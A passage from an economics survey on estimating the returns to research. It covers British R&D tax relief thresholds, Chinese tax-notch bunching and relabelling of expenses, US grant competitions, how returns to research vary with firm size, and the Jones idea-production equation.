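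The European exclusions have similar problems. A firm may learn from its foreign customers or its partners, and so innovate more with the same research budget. Secrecy and trademarks protect prices as well as encouraging innovation. A study of seven European countries, which Mairesse and colleagues report, found that more productive firms sold more abroad, so foreign sales may result from productivity as much as they cause research.

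The direct evidence on public funding is mixed. Researchers who added public support to the innovation equation found no further effect on innovation among Flemish firms, as the exclusion requires, but did find a link among Colombian firms. Funding has another weakness in the four-country study, where it strongly predicts whether a firm does research but has little and inconsistent effect on how much. The innovation equation uses the predicted amount of research, so the estimates depend more on foreign sales, cooperation and sources of information.

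The model also assumes that research effort follows the same pattern in firms that report no research as in firms that do. The share of sampled firms that did no continuous research ranged from 60 per cent in Germany to 79 per cent in Spain, so for most firms the second stage uses an estimate of research effort inferred from the minority that did. Those estimates are wrong if informal work on the factory floor follows a different pattern from formal research spending.

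Theory rarely determines which variables belong in which equation, and Mairesse and colleagues admit that researchers often choose based on what their data allow them to estimate. A model can also produce estimates without a credible exclusion, because the predictions are nonlinear functions of the firm's characteristics while the next equation is linear. The result then depends on the assumed nonlinear form.

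### From one year to several

Most applications use only one observation per firm. The survey covers innovations from the three years ending in the year productivity is measured, so the data can't show whether innovation came before higher productivity or after it. Griffith and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

Following firms over time is difficult because statistical agencies draw a new sample for each survey. The second British survey had 1,596 manufacturers and the third had 4,567, but only 509 were in both. In an Italian study of 9,462 firms from three surveys, 608 were in all three.

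The available panel data partly support the order of the stages. Raymond and colleagues (2015) found that in the Netherlands and France past innovation helped to predict productivity, but past productivity did not help to predict innovation. In Argentina and Mexico, however, Demmel and colleagues (2017) found that firms that were already more productive went on to innovate more. A model that runs only from research to output is therefore too simple for Argentina and Mexico, though it is reasonable for the Netherlands and France.

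Panels also allow within-firm estimates, which remove the effect of the pump maker's chief engineer for as long as she stays. A multi-country study by Morris (2018) suggests that cross-section estimates overstate the link between innovation and productivity. Part of the difference between cross-section and within-firm estimates may again be attenuation, since Mairesse and Robin (2017) found more measurement error in innovation than in research spending in French surveys.

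## Tax thresholds and grant competitions as natural experiments

In August 2008 the British government doubled the size limit for its more generous tax relief on research. A company with assets of €85 million could now qualify, although it might otherwise hardly differ from one with €87 million, which could not. This comes close to an experiment because the rule changed the price of research for only some firms, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their scientists. Panel regressions cannot guarantee that differences in price are unrelated to quality in this way, however many characteristics they control for.

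### The British size limit

Under the British scheme a company deducts more from its taxable profit than it spent on research. After the 2008 reform, small and medium-sized companies could deduct £1.75 for every £1 of research, while large ones could deduct £1.30. Smaller companies without profits could take a cash payment instead. The reform also doubled the limits on assets, sales and employment that define a small or medium-sized company, raising the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million.

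Economists summarise such rules in the user cost of research, which is the yearly cost to a firm of holding one more pound of research capital:

$$c=\frac{1-D}{1-\tau}\,(i+\delta)$$

The fraction is the same after-tax price of research that Bloom and colleagues calculated for American firms, i is the interest rate and δ is the depreciation rate. With interest at 5 per cent, depreciation at 15 per cent and a tax rate of 28 per cent, the user cost is 0.177 for a large company and 0.142 for a smaller one. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) applied the scheme's detailed rules in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation* and calculated averages of 0.19 for large companies and 0.15 for smaller ones.

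They studied the reform with a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just below a cut-off with firms just above it:

$$PAT_i^{\text{post}}=\alpha+\beta E_i+f(z_i)+\mu\,PAT_i^{\text{pre}}+\varepsilon_i$$

PAT is the firm's average number of patents a year, before and after the reform, and z is its assets in 2007. E equals 1 if those assets were at or below €86 million and 0 otherwise, and f is a straight line fitted separately on each side of that limit. The coefficient β measures the jump in patenting at the limit. Larger firms tend to patent more, but a smooth relationship with size cannot produce a jump at €86 million.

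The design fails if firms can choose their side of the limit. A company that wanted the relief might hold its assets down, and the companies that did so would probably be those planning the most research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore used assets in 2007, because the government announced the starting date only on 16 July 2008. Parliament had passed parts of the reform in 2007, but firms had not clustered below €86 million in that year's accounts. The 2007 figures still affected a company's status in 2009, because a company changed category only after two consecutive years on the other side of the limit. The limits on assets, sales and employment applied together, but the economists relied on assets because 97 per cent of British companies reported them, compared with 15 per cent for sales and 5 per cent for employment.

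The main sample had 5,744 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million. Only 171 of them patented anything in 2006–08, which is why the averages in the table are so low.

| Yearly outcome per firm | Average, 2006–08 | Jump at the limit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, 2009–11 | £74,000 | £63,400 | £32,100 |
| Patents, 2009–13 | 0.066 | 0.052 | 0.019 |

The jump in patents appeared only after the reform. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues repeated the calculation at false limits between €71 million and €101 million, and the estimate was largest at the true limit. Patents in the top quarter of their field for citations also increased, so firms were not merely filing trivial ones.

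A simpler comparison of all smaller firms with all larger ones, before and after the reform, gives a misleadingly small gain of 0.026 patents. The recession of 2008–09 probably hit smaller firms harder and hid part of the effect. Allowing for that difference raises the estimate to 0.047 patents.

### From the tax relief to an elasticity

At the limit, patents rose by 79 per cent of their earlier average and research spending by 86 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an elasticity of patents with respect to research of about 0.9, but Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report an elasticity of about 0.5. They used the limit as an instrument for research spending and found that an extra £1 million of research a year produced 0.43 patents, or roughly one patent for every $3 million.

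The two figures probably differ because the instrumented equation controls for a firm's earlier patents but not for its earlier research. In 2007, firms just below the limit were already spending about £82,000 a year more on research than firms just above it. That gap could be due to chance (its standard error was £59,000), but any part of it that lasted counts as an effect of the reform in the instrumented equation, which makes the same patents seem to have required more research.

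Neither figure is precise. The estimate of 0.43 patents has a standard error of 0.24, so a range of two standard errors on either side covers elasticities from about zero to about 1. The instrument is also weak, with a first-stage F statistic of about 6, when economists usually want at least 10. A test designed for weak instruments still rejects an effect of zero. The reform is therefore good evidence that more research leads to more patents, but it does not show whether the elasticity is closer to the 0.3 of some within-firm estimates or to the 1 found between large firms.

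Using the limit as an instrument also assumes that the tax relief affects patents only through research. A company might instead have spent its tax saving on patent lawyers to protect inventions it already had. That could explain a burst of patents in 2009, but it is unlikely to explain an increase that lasted until 2015 without a fall in patent quality.

Another problem is that the spending data come from the tax claims themselves. A more generous rate gives a company more reason to claim everything it can, including work it would not otherwise have called research. Recorded spending would then rise by more than actual research, and the estimated patent elasticity would be too low.

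Assets in 2007 predicted eligibility imperfectly, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues had to allow for this when estimating how strongly firms respond to the cost of research. Among firms that did research, being below the limit raised the chance of claiming at the small-company rate by 35 percentage points. Dividing the jump of 0.052 patents by 0.353 gives an effect of 0.147 patents for a firm that switched category, which would take it from 0.066 patents a year to 0.213. This is an increase of 106 per cent relative to the midpoint of those two numbers. The user cost differed by 27 per cent between the categories, so each 1 per cent fall in user cost went with about 3.9 per cent more patents. The corresponding figure for research spending was 4.1 per cent.

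Most earlier studies had found that research spending rises by 1 to 2 per cent. The British estimate has changed between versions of the study. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2016), in *Do tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation*, gave 2.6 per cent for research spending. In the abstract of the published article, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation* (2023), they claim more cautiously that the data rule out a patent response below 2 per cent.

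### Looking for spillovers at the same limit

Researchers can also use the limit to test for spillovers. If a firm just below €86 million did more research because of the relief, its technological neighbours should have gained more than the neighbours of a firm just above. Whether a firm fell below the limit is unrelated to the opportunities in its field, so this comparison avoids the reflection problem.

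Dechezleprêtre and colleagues counted two firms as neighbours if most of their patents were in the same technology class and their proximity was above 0.75. Across all 156,908 pairs, having a neighbour below the limit had no detectable effect on a firm's patents, with an estimated change of −0.001 a year (standard error 0.009). In classes with at most 200 firms, however, the gain was 0.085 patents (standard error 0.033), compared with an average of 0.286 before the reform.

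They had expected this pattern, because one company can have little effect on a field in which thousands of others work. But they chose the 200-firm cutoff after seeing how the estimate varied with class size, and 96 per cent of the pairs are in classes above it. A version of the test without a cutoff also showed the effect shrinking as classes grew, which makes the pattern more credible.

The size of the spillover is harder to believe. The small classes contained 146 firms near the limit, with about 46 neighbours each. If every neighbour gained 0.085 patents a year, one firm's neighbours together gained about 3.9. The firm's own research rose by roughly £884,000, far more than in the full sample, because this test included only firms that already patented. At 0.43 patents per million pounds, that increase gave the firm about 0.4 patents. The spillover could be ten times as large as the direct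 effect, but with so few firms, the estimate supports the existence of spillovers more strongly than their size.

### Bunching and relabelling in China

Firms could choose their side of the threshold in China's InnoCom programme, which from 2008 cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent for approved high-technology companies. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 6 per cent of its sales on research if it was small, 4 per cent if it was medium-sized and 3 per cent if it was large. It also needed enough graduates on its staff and enough sales of high-technology products.

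Economists call such a threshold a notch because crossing it changes the tax rate on all of a firm's profit. For example, a large company with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million might spend 8.7 million on research, or 2.9 per cent of sales. Spending another 0.3 million would raise its research spending to 3 per cent of sales and cut its tax bill by about 3 million.

Many firms responded by reporting research spending exactly at their threshold. Firms just above it were therefore those that had chosen to qualify, and comparing them with firms just below would no longer compare like with like. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used the crowding itself as evidence, a method called bunching estimation. They sorted firms into narrow ranges of research intensity, meaning research as a share of sales,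 and fitted a curve to the number of firms in each range:

$$n_j=\sum_{k=0}^{p}b_k d_j^{\,k}+g_j\,\mathbf{1}[d^-\le d_j\le d^+]+v_j$$

Here n is the number of firms in range j and d is their research intensity. The polynomial, with coefficients b, describes a smooth distribution. The term with g lets the counts depart from that curve between d⁻ and d⁺, the region in which the tax cut could have changed a firm's choice. Extending the curve through this region gives an estimate of how many firms would have been there without the programme. Chen and colleagues chose the region so that the number of firms missing below the threshold equalled the surplus at and above it.

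In 2011 the programme raised average reported research intensity within the affected region by 10 per cent for small firms, 17 per cent for medium-sized firms and 25 per cent for large firms. Yet half of the large firms and 80 per cent of the small firms that could have moved up to the threshold did not, presumably because they could not meet the other conditions or found certification too costly. Foreign-owned companies provide a useful check because they already had low tax rates before 2008 and showed no bunching then. After the reform abolished those rates, large foreign-owned firms also bunched at 3 per cent.

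Some of the reported increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese firms record research within their administrative expenses, so a firm can reach its threshold by reclassifying a manager's salary or a business trip. Other administrative expenses dropped exactly at the threshold, by 1.4 per cent of sales at small firms, 1.3 per cent at medium-sized firms and 0.8 per cent at large firms. There would be no obvious reason for this drop if firms had reached the threshold only by doing more research. At large firms, the drop was about a quarter of the 3 per cent of sales they needed to reach the threshold.

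Those drops do not measure relabelling directly. Firms that chose to qualify may have had unusual costs to begin with, and some may have been correcting earlier accounts that recorded too little research. To estimate the relabelled share, Chen and colleagues built a model in which a firm chooses both how much research to do and how much to report. Relabelling carries a risk of punishment that depends on the share of false research. Real research raises next year's productivity:

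$$\omega_{it}=0.725\,\omega_{i,t-1}+\epsilon\log R_{i,t-1}+u_{it}$$

where ω is the logarithm of productivity, R is real research and ϵ is the effect to be estimated. The costs of expanding research and of obtaining certification vary between firms.

They then simulated many firms and searched for the parameter values that best reproduced the real data. They used the size of the bunching to infer how attractive it was to qualify, and the drop in administrative expenses to infer how much firms relied on relabelling to do so. The relation between research and productivity helped to determine ϵ. The best fit implied that 24.2 per cent of reported research was relabelled spending and that doubling real research would raise productivity by 9 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a price elasticity of demand of 5 taken from other studies, but they are consistent with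 the simpler bunching estimates.

Relabelling can badly distort estimates of a knowledge production function. Suppose a firm raises its reported research from 2 to 3 per cent of sales, an increase of half, but 24.2 per cent of the new total is false. Its real research has risen by only 14 per cent. If the true elasticity of output with respect to research is 0.1, output rises by 1.3 per cent, and an economist using the reported figures will estimate 0.03. Chen and colleagues argue that the return to Chinese research appears low partly because of relabelling.

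### Ranked applicants for American grants

Grant competitions also create cut-offs. The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund them in that order until the money runs out, so the last winner and the first loser should be similar. Howell collected the rankings for 428 first-stage competitions from 1995 to 2013, which averaged about 11 applicants and fewer than two winners each. She counted each applicant's position from the cut-off in its own competition, which let her analyse all the competitions together.

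First-stage grants are small, about $150,000 in recent years, but Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that winning one roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version, reported a rise from 10 to 19 per cent. According to the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, she also found that winners' citation-weighted patents rose by at least 30 per cent. The effects were stronger for firms short of finance. Howell concluded that the money itself mattered, and judged it unlikely that the grants worked by showing investors which firms were good.

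Each grant competition has about 11 applicants, so two with neighbouring ranks may differ more in quality than two British firms with €85 million and €87 million in assets. The grant results therefore depend more on the statistical adjustment for rank than the British results do on the adjustment for size.

The larger second-stage grants had much less effect than the first-stage grants. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports no measurable effect apart from a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners did not apply for a second grant, and she found evidence that those who did apply were a weaker group. The result therefore does not show that more money would have been useless to the firms that did not apply.

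The terms of a competition may also matter. The US Air Force ran some competitions that specified the technology it wanted and others that let firms propose their own ideas. Howell, Rathje and colleagues, in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared winners and losers within each type and found that awards in the open competitions led to more military use of new technology, measured by later defence contracts. A single elasticity for all public grants would hide such differences.

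### From public science to private patents

Much public money pays for university research that other people turn into products, so counting only the recipients' own patents would miss most of its effect. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) traced funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to company patents. They used publication records to link grants to the private inventions that drew on them, then compared research areas that had received different amounts of funding.

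Promising areas tend to attract more money, so estimating the effect of funding requires differences in funding that do not reflect promise. The NIH's rules for reviewing applications create such differences. Its review committees each specialise in a branch of science, while the institutes that pay for grants mostly specialise in diseases or parts of the body. An application's chances depend on its rank among those its committee reviews, so it does better when the others happen to be weak. Two areas of equal merit can therefore receive different amounts of money by chance.

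An additional $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents, according to the paper's abstract. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), an NBER summary of an early version, gives 3.1. The cost is therefore $3.2 million to $4.3 million per patent. The similarity to the British figure of $3 million means little, because the British patents belonged to the firms that did the research, while the NIH figure leaves out all the results of public science that did not lead to a company patent.

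Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants to small energy firms using chance differences in state funding. Some American states add their own money when a local firm wins a federal grant. Two technologies may receive equal federal funding, but one may receive more in total because its winners happen to be in states that add more. Myers and Lanahan related these differences to later patenting by other inventors, both nearby and in similar technologies. Because they did not rely on citations, they could detect spillovers that citations do not record.

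For every additional patent by a grant recipient, others produced three more. Sixty per cent of those spillovers were in the United States, so about 2.8 of every four additional patents were American, counting the recipient's own. Many of the spillovers were in technologies substantially different from those the grants had supported. The British spillover test covered only spillovers within a technology class, so it would have missed these, and the usual proximity weights would give them little importance.

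### Whose response the estimates measure

A natural experiment measures the effect of research among the firms whose research it changed. Economists call this a local effect. If m is the number of patents that another £1 million of research brings firm i, and ΔR is the amount by which the policy raised that firm's research, the instrumented estimate is in simple cases

$$\hat m=\frac{\sum_i \Delta R_i\,m_i}{\sum_i \Delta R_i}$$

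Suppose a firm short of cash would get 1 patent per additional £1 million of research spending and raises its spending by £300,000, while a rich competitor would get 0.2 patents per additional £1 million and raises its spending by £20,000. The estimate is 0.95 patents per £1 million, although the average of the two firms is 0.6. The estimate is close to the first firm's figure because it weights each firm by how much it raised its spending in response.

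Something like this seems to have happened in Britain. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues divided industries by how much cash firms typically held relative to their capital. The jump at the limit was 0.113 patents a year in industries with little cash and 0.001, with a standard error of 0.018, in the others. The average effect of 0.052 therefore describes neither group, and the evidence gives no reason to expect large, well-financed companies to respond in the same way. Most of the increase came from firms that already did research, since hardly any others started because of the relief.

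This pattern casts doubt on the user-cost elasticity of 4. Dividing the increase in research by the fall in user cost assumes that firms responded to a lower price. But the relief also gave them cash, which may matter much more than the lower price to a firm that banks will not lend to. The grants Howell studied did not lower the price of additional research, yet they led to more patents. Cutting the user cost by a quarter for companies with plenty of cash could have a much smaller effect.

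Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated that British business research would have been 14 per cent lower in 2006–11 without the tax relief. Large companies received most of the money, but the researchers had no comparable threshold for them, so they assumed an elasticity of 1.4, the lowest value they could not reject for smaller companies. That choice is cautious given their results, but it still relies on a response measured in much smaller firms.

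These designs also leave out anything that affects both sides of a cut-off equally. If tax relief leads companies to compete for the same engineers, the comparison cannot detect the resulting rise in salaries, because it affects firms just above €86 million as well as those just below. A policy that expands research across a whole economy may then add less research than the estimates imply, although Britain can limit this problem by drawing on researchers from abroad. The British data are also too short to show whether returns diminish over decades of rising research, since the patent data end in 2015, seven years after the reform, and the spending data end in 2011.

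### Comparison with regression estimates

The table sets these results beside the regression estimates from earlier sections.

| Quantity | Natural experiment | Regressions and earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of patents with respect to research | 0.5–0.9 (Britain) | 0.3–0.6 within firms; 0.8–1.04 between larger firms |
| Increase in research when its user cost falls by 1% | about 4% (Britain) | 1–2% in most studies; 0.4% for listed American firms |
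| Productivity gain from doubling research | 9% (China) | 4–15%, from elasticities of 0.05–0.20 |
| Others' patents per patent by the recipient | 3 (US energy grants) | No direct equivalent |

The comparison in the first row is reasonably fair, because both columns relate a firm's own patents to its own spending over a few years. But the American panels followed large manufacturers with regular research programmes, while most of the British firms did no research. The upper British figure of 0.9 is also a simple ratio of two jumps, and the uncertainty around either British figure covers the whole range of the panel estimates.

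The gap in the second row is probably mainly due to differences between the firms. The estimate of 0.4 comes from listed companies, which can usually raise money elsewhere. The third row compares a change in yearly research with a change in the accumulated stock. In the Chinese model, as in Doraszelski and Jaumandreu's, the gains from permanently higher research build up over several years, so the long-run effect would be well above 9 per cent. The agreement with the regressions is therefore less close than it looks.

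The table leaves out Howell's finding that grants increased firms' citation-weighted patents by at least 30 per cent. Converting that figure into an elasticity would require knowing how much research each firm did before the grant and how much of the grant money it spent on research.

The best comparison uses both methods on the same firms. When Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did this, ordinary regressions gave a smaller effect of research on patents than using the tax threshold as an instrument did. Attenuation could explain the difference, because random errors in recorded spending bias regression estimates toward zero and the instrument removes that bias. Regressions would then understate what research yields at companies in general. The difference could also arise because the instrument gives more weight to firms short of cash, which may have had good projects waiting for money. The higher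 estimate would then apply mainly to those firms.

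## Firm size and returns to scale in research

In his later work, Joseph Schumpeter suggested that large firms make more than their share of technological advances. *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (Cohen, Levin and Mowery, 1987) lists four arguments for this claim. Large firms can pay for risky projects from their own profits. Research may be more efficient on a large scale. A firm with high sales can spread the cost of an improvement over more units. Researchers may also achieve more in a company that is good at marketing and financial planning.

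Only the argument about efficiency concerns returns to scale in research itself, meaning whether ten times as much research yields more or less than ten times as much new knowledge. Most studies of firm size have instead measured whether research spending rises in proportion to sales, or whether patents rise in proportion to research spending. Neither measure necessarily shows how efficient a firm's research is. A large firm may spend heavily on research because it can easily finance it, and it may have few patents per dollar because it works on improvements that are hard to patent.

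### Research spending and sales

Bound and colleagues found that research spending was almost proportional to sales among the American manufacturers that reported any research in 1976, with an elasticity of 0.97. A more flexible equation gave an elasticity of 0.7 at sales of $1 million and 1.2 at $1 billion, so the smallest and largest firms spent a larger share of their sales on research than those in between. Bound and colleagues pointed out that this pattern does not necessarily imply increasing returns in research. The comparison leaves out many small firms, because only about half of those with sales below $100 million reported any research, compared with 12 of the 13 with sales above $10 billion.

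These figures treat each company as a single business, although most large manufacturers have many. Cohen and colleagues used Federal Trade Commission data that separated these businesses, covering 2,494 units of 345 companies in the mid-1970s. At first, units of larger companies seemed to do slightly more research relative to their sales. The effect was tiny. A company would have needed another $17 billion in sales to raise a unit's research by one percentage point of the unit's sales.

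About half of even that effect came from seven of the 1,797 units that did research. Two of the seven made products unlike anything else in their official industry, and two sold military goods, for which the Pentagon may have reimbursed some of the research. Without the seven units, the size of the unit and its parent company together explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in research intensity, while industry explained nearly half. Size had no significant effect once the equation allowed for industry. Larger units were more likely to do research, but among the units that did, the larger ones spent no more relative to their sales. Nearly all the companies were among the thousand largest American manufacturers, so these results may not apply to small independent firms.

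### Patents per dollar

In the 1976 data, firms with both research spending and patents typically had about two patents per million dollars of research. Small research programmes had many more patents per dollar than large ones. Because no single curve fitted the whole range, Bound and colleagues divided the sample at $2 million of research spending. The table shows the elasticity of patents with respect to research in three models that use the patent counts directly. An elasticity below 1 means that patents per dollar fall as spending rises.

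| Group and research spending | Poisson | Negative binomial | Nonlinear least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller programmes, at $100,000 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Smaller programmes, at $2 million | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Larger programmes, at $2 million | 1.43 | 0.85 | 1.97 |
| Larger programmes, at $100 million | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

They tentatively concluded that patents rise almost in proportion to research spending above $2 million, with decreasing returns setting in somewhere above $100 million. But the estimates are fragile. At $2 million, the boundary between the two groups of firms, the Poisson model gives an elasticity of 0.64 for one group and 1.43 for the other.

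The small firms in these data tend to be unusually successful, perhaps because of their research, so Bound and colleagues did not conclude that small firms in general earn a higher return on research.

Comparing patents per dollar only among firms that have patents creates a further bias. Suppose every firm gets an average of two patents per million dollars of R&D. A firm that spends $10 million expects 20 patents and is almost certain to get at least one. A firm that spends $100,000 expects 0.2 and, under the Poisson model, has only an 18 per cent chance of getting any. The small firms that do get a patent average 1.1 each, or 11 per million dollars, even though the true average for firms of their size is two.

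The same problem affects patents per employee. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, found that this ratio fell steeply with size among American firms that had at least one patent in every five-year period. A firm with one employee therefore needed at least one patent per employee to be included. Akcigit and Kerr allowed for this by applying the same rule to the simulated firms in their model, but the decline in the raw data overstates the difference between small and large firms.

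The count models in the table include firms without patents, so they avoid this bias, but they have other problems. Bound and colleagues could not match about a third of domestic corporate patents to a company, and some of these probably belonged to subsidiaries of large firms. Bound and colleagues also expected errors from relying on a single year's figures to be far worse for small firms. Attenuation from such errors would make the elasticity for small programmes too low.

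Other evidence suggests that part of the decline is real. *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, by Clancy and Dyèvre, reviews several studies that do not rely on patents. In one study of consumer goods, the largest firms introduced about half as many new products as the smallest, relative to the number they already sold. After an adjustment for quality, their rate was more than 80 per cent lower. A reluctance to patent is also unlikely to explain large firms' low ratios, since 69 per cent of firms with sales above $1 billion rated patents as important, compared with 24 per cent of those with sales below $10 million.

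### Cost spreading

Large firms spend as much on research relative to sales as small firms do, which is puzzling if research yields less at large firms. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, explain this by cost spreading. A firm that makes more units gains more from the same improvement, so it is willing to pay for research that a smaller firm would find unprofitable.

In a simple version of the idea, a firm sells q units and each patented improvement lowers the cost of a unit by s. If research spending of R produces P(R) patents, with diminishing returns, the firm chooses R to maximise

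$$q\,s\,P(R)-R$$

It keeps spending until another dollar of research would save only a dollar, which happens when

$$q\,s\,P'(R)=1$$

where P′ is the number of patents from an additional dollar. The larger q is, the lower P′ can fall before the firm stops.

Suppose each patent saves 10 cents a unit. A small firm sells 10 million units, a large firm sells 40 million, and both can choose from the same list of projects.

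| Research spending | Additional patents | Saving for the small firm | Saving for the large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 12 | $12.0m | $48.0m |
| Second $10 million | 6 | $6.0m | $24.0m |
| Third $10 million | 4 | $4.0m | $16.0m |
| Fourth $10 million | 3 | $3.0m | $12.0m |
| Fifth $10 million | 2.4 | $2.4m | $9.6m |

The small firm stops after spending $10 million, because the next $10 million would save it only $6 million. The large firm stops after spending $40 million. Their results are:

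| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $10m | $40m |
| Research per unit sold | $1 | $1 |
| Patents | 12 | 25 |
| Patents per million dollars | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Total saving | $12m | $100m |
| Saving per dollar of research | $1.20 | $2.50 |

The large firm gets half as many patents per dollar as the small firm but saves twice as much per dollar. The two laboratories are equally good. If the small firm spent $40 million, as the large firm does, it would also get 25 patents, but it would save only $25 million from them. An economist who compared the two firms would estimate an elasticity of patents with respect to research of 0.53 and might wrongly conclude that the large laboratory was worse.

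A falling ratio of patents to spending across firms therefore does not by itself show that large laboratories are worse at research. In the example, the ratio falls because of diminishing returns that any laboratory would face if it spent as much. Nor does it follow that society should replace the large firm with four small ones. If the four kept their inventions to themselves, they would save $48 million between them, less than half of what the large firm saves. If they made 48 different inventions and shared them all, they would save $192 million. The better arrangement depends on whether small firms duplicate one another's research and how easily they can license the results.

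The model assumes that a firm profits from an invention only by using it in its own production. This is more realistic for a better manufacturing process than for a new product. *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* (1996), a companion paper by Cohen and Klepper, argues that process innovations are harder to sell separately and lead to less growth, so the return to process research depends more on the firm's current output. Larger firms should therefore devote a larger share of their research to processes. Akcigit and Kerr found this pattern in American surveys from 1979 to 1989, with a correlation of 0.22 between firm size and the process share of research.

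Clancy and Dyèvre's *Big firms have different incentives* cites a 1994 survey of industrial laboratories in which 23 per cent considered patents effective for protecting process innovations, compared with 35 per cent for product innovations. If large firms do more process research than small firms, this difference would lower their patent counts even when their research is equally inventive.

### Radical inventions

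Cost spreading explains why large firms might have fewer patents per dollar, but small firms could also be making more important inventions. Akcigit and Kerr distinguish internal innovation, which improves a firm's existing products, from external innovation, which adds product lines the firm does not own. A new firm has no products to improve, so all its innovation is external. Patents that cited none of their owner's earlier work received more citations from other firms than patents that mostly cited it, which suggests that external innovations are more influential.

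They then examined the share of each firm's patents that ranked in the top tenth of their field and year by citations from other firms. The average share was about 10 per cent, and it was about one percentage point lower for a firm with 370 employees than for a firm with 17. By this measure, major inventions make up a larger share of small firms' patents, but the difference is modest, and a large firm with many more patents will usually have more major ones in total. The measure also excludes a firm's citations to its own patents, so a large company gets no credit for developing its own breakthrough.

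In Akcigit and Kerr's estimated model, a major innovation costs 25 per cent more for a firm at the 90th percentile of size than for the median innovative firm. They attribute the differences in what firms invent to investment choices rather than to differences in research ability. This is partly an assumption, because they gave firms of every size access to the same kinds of innovation. Entrants account for only 25.7 per cent of the growth from innovation in the model. Established firms account for the rest, mostly by expanding into new product lines.

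The balance between research and development may also change as firms grow. Becker, Hottenrott and Mukherjee (2022) followed firms from 2000 to 2015 and found that larger ones devoted a smaller share of their R&D spending to research. The productivity gains from research also declined with firm size, so large firms may have good reason to concentrate on development.

### Are large laboratories less productive?

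A more direct test compares similar researchers who join firms of different sizes. Clancy and Dyèvre describe a study by Akcigit and Goldschlag that matched inventors with similar careers, some of whom moved to young firms and others to old firms with more than 1,000 employees. Those who joined the large, old firms then produced 6 per cent fewer patent applications and earned 13 per cent more than those who joined young firms. The higher pay alone would reduce patents per dollar. The lower number of patent applications could mean that large firms use inventors less well, or that they assign them to improvements that rarely lead to patents. The study also cannot separate the effect of firm size from that of firm age.

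Some evidence suggests that large firms are more efficient at developing drugs. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) used project records from 12 American companies and found that the cost of each approved drug was lower at larger firms. Approved drugs are a better measure of useful output than patents, but 12 companies in one industry are too few to support a general rule.

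In *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle*, Knott and Vieregger tried to resolve the puzzle by measuring research productivity as the elasticity of a firm's revenue with respect to its own research spending, rather than by patent counts. Both research spending and productivity by this measure increased with firm size. ITIF's *Large Firms Actually Are Good At Innovation, Too* presented their work as a challenge to the belief that small firms innovate and large ones copy.

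Revenue captures process improvements that patents miss, but it also reflects a large firm's power to charge higher prices. Firm size may also result from research productivity, because firms whose research is unusually productive tend to grow large.

Cost spreading alone does not explain this result. Each firm in the example stops when further research would cost more than it saved, so the last dollar spent on research earns about the same return at both. If both also spend the same share of revenue on research, the elasticity of revenue with respect to research should be about the same. A higher elasticity at large firms would mean that they should spend a larger share of revenue on research than small firms do, or that some of the revenue attributed to research comes from something else. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on each firm's prices and an instrument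 for its research spending.

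## Research effort and progress over time

Studies of firms cannot show whether discoveries are generally becoming harder to make, because their year constants usually absorb any decline that all firms share. To measure such a decline, economists relate the progress of a whole economy, or of a single technology, to the total research effort behind it over many years.

### The Jones equation

Charles Jones introduced the standard equation for this in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research organisation Epoch AI, write it as

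$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, A. Studies of whole economies usually measure A by total factor productivity. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The Greek letters have different meanings here than in earlier sections.

The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more people do research at the same time. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

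The exponent β describes how growth changes as technology advances while research effort stays the same. If β is positive, each further percentage point of progress takes more research than the last. For example, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, an economy that has doubled its productivity needs 8.6 times as much research (2 to the power 3.1) to keep growing at the same rate. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. If both exponents are zero, technology improves at the same rate regardless of research effort.

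When technology grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must also be constant. The gain from rising effort then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, so that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology:

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

The ratio r is called the returns to research effort. If r is 0.3 and research effort grows by 10 per cent a year, technology grows by 3 per cent a year. Economists can therefore estimate r with very little data by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This growth-ratio method is reliable only if growth is steady.

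### Are ideas getting harder to find?

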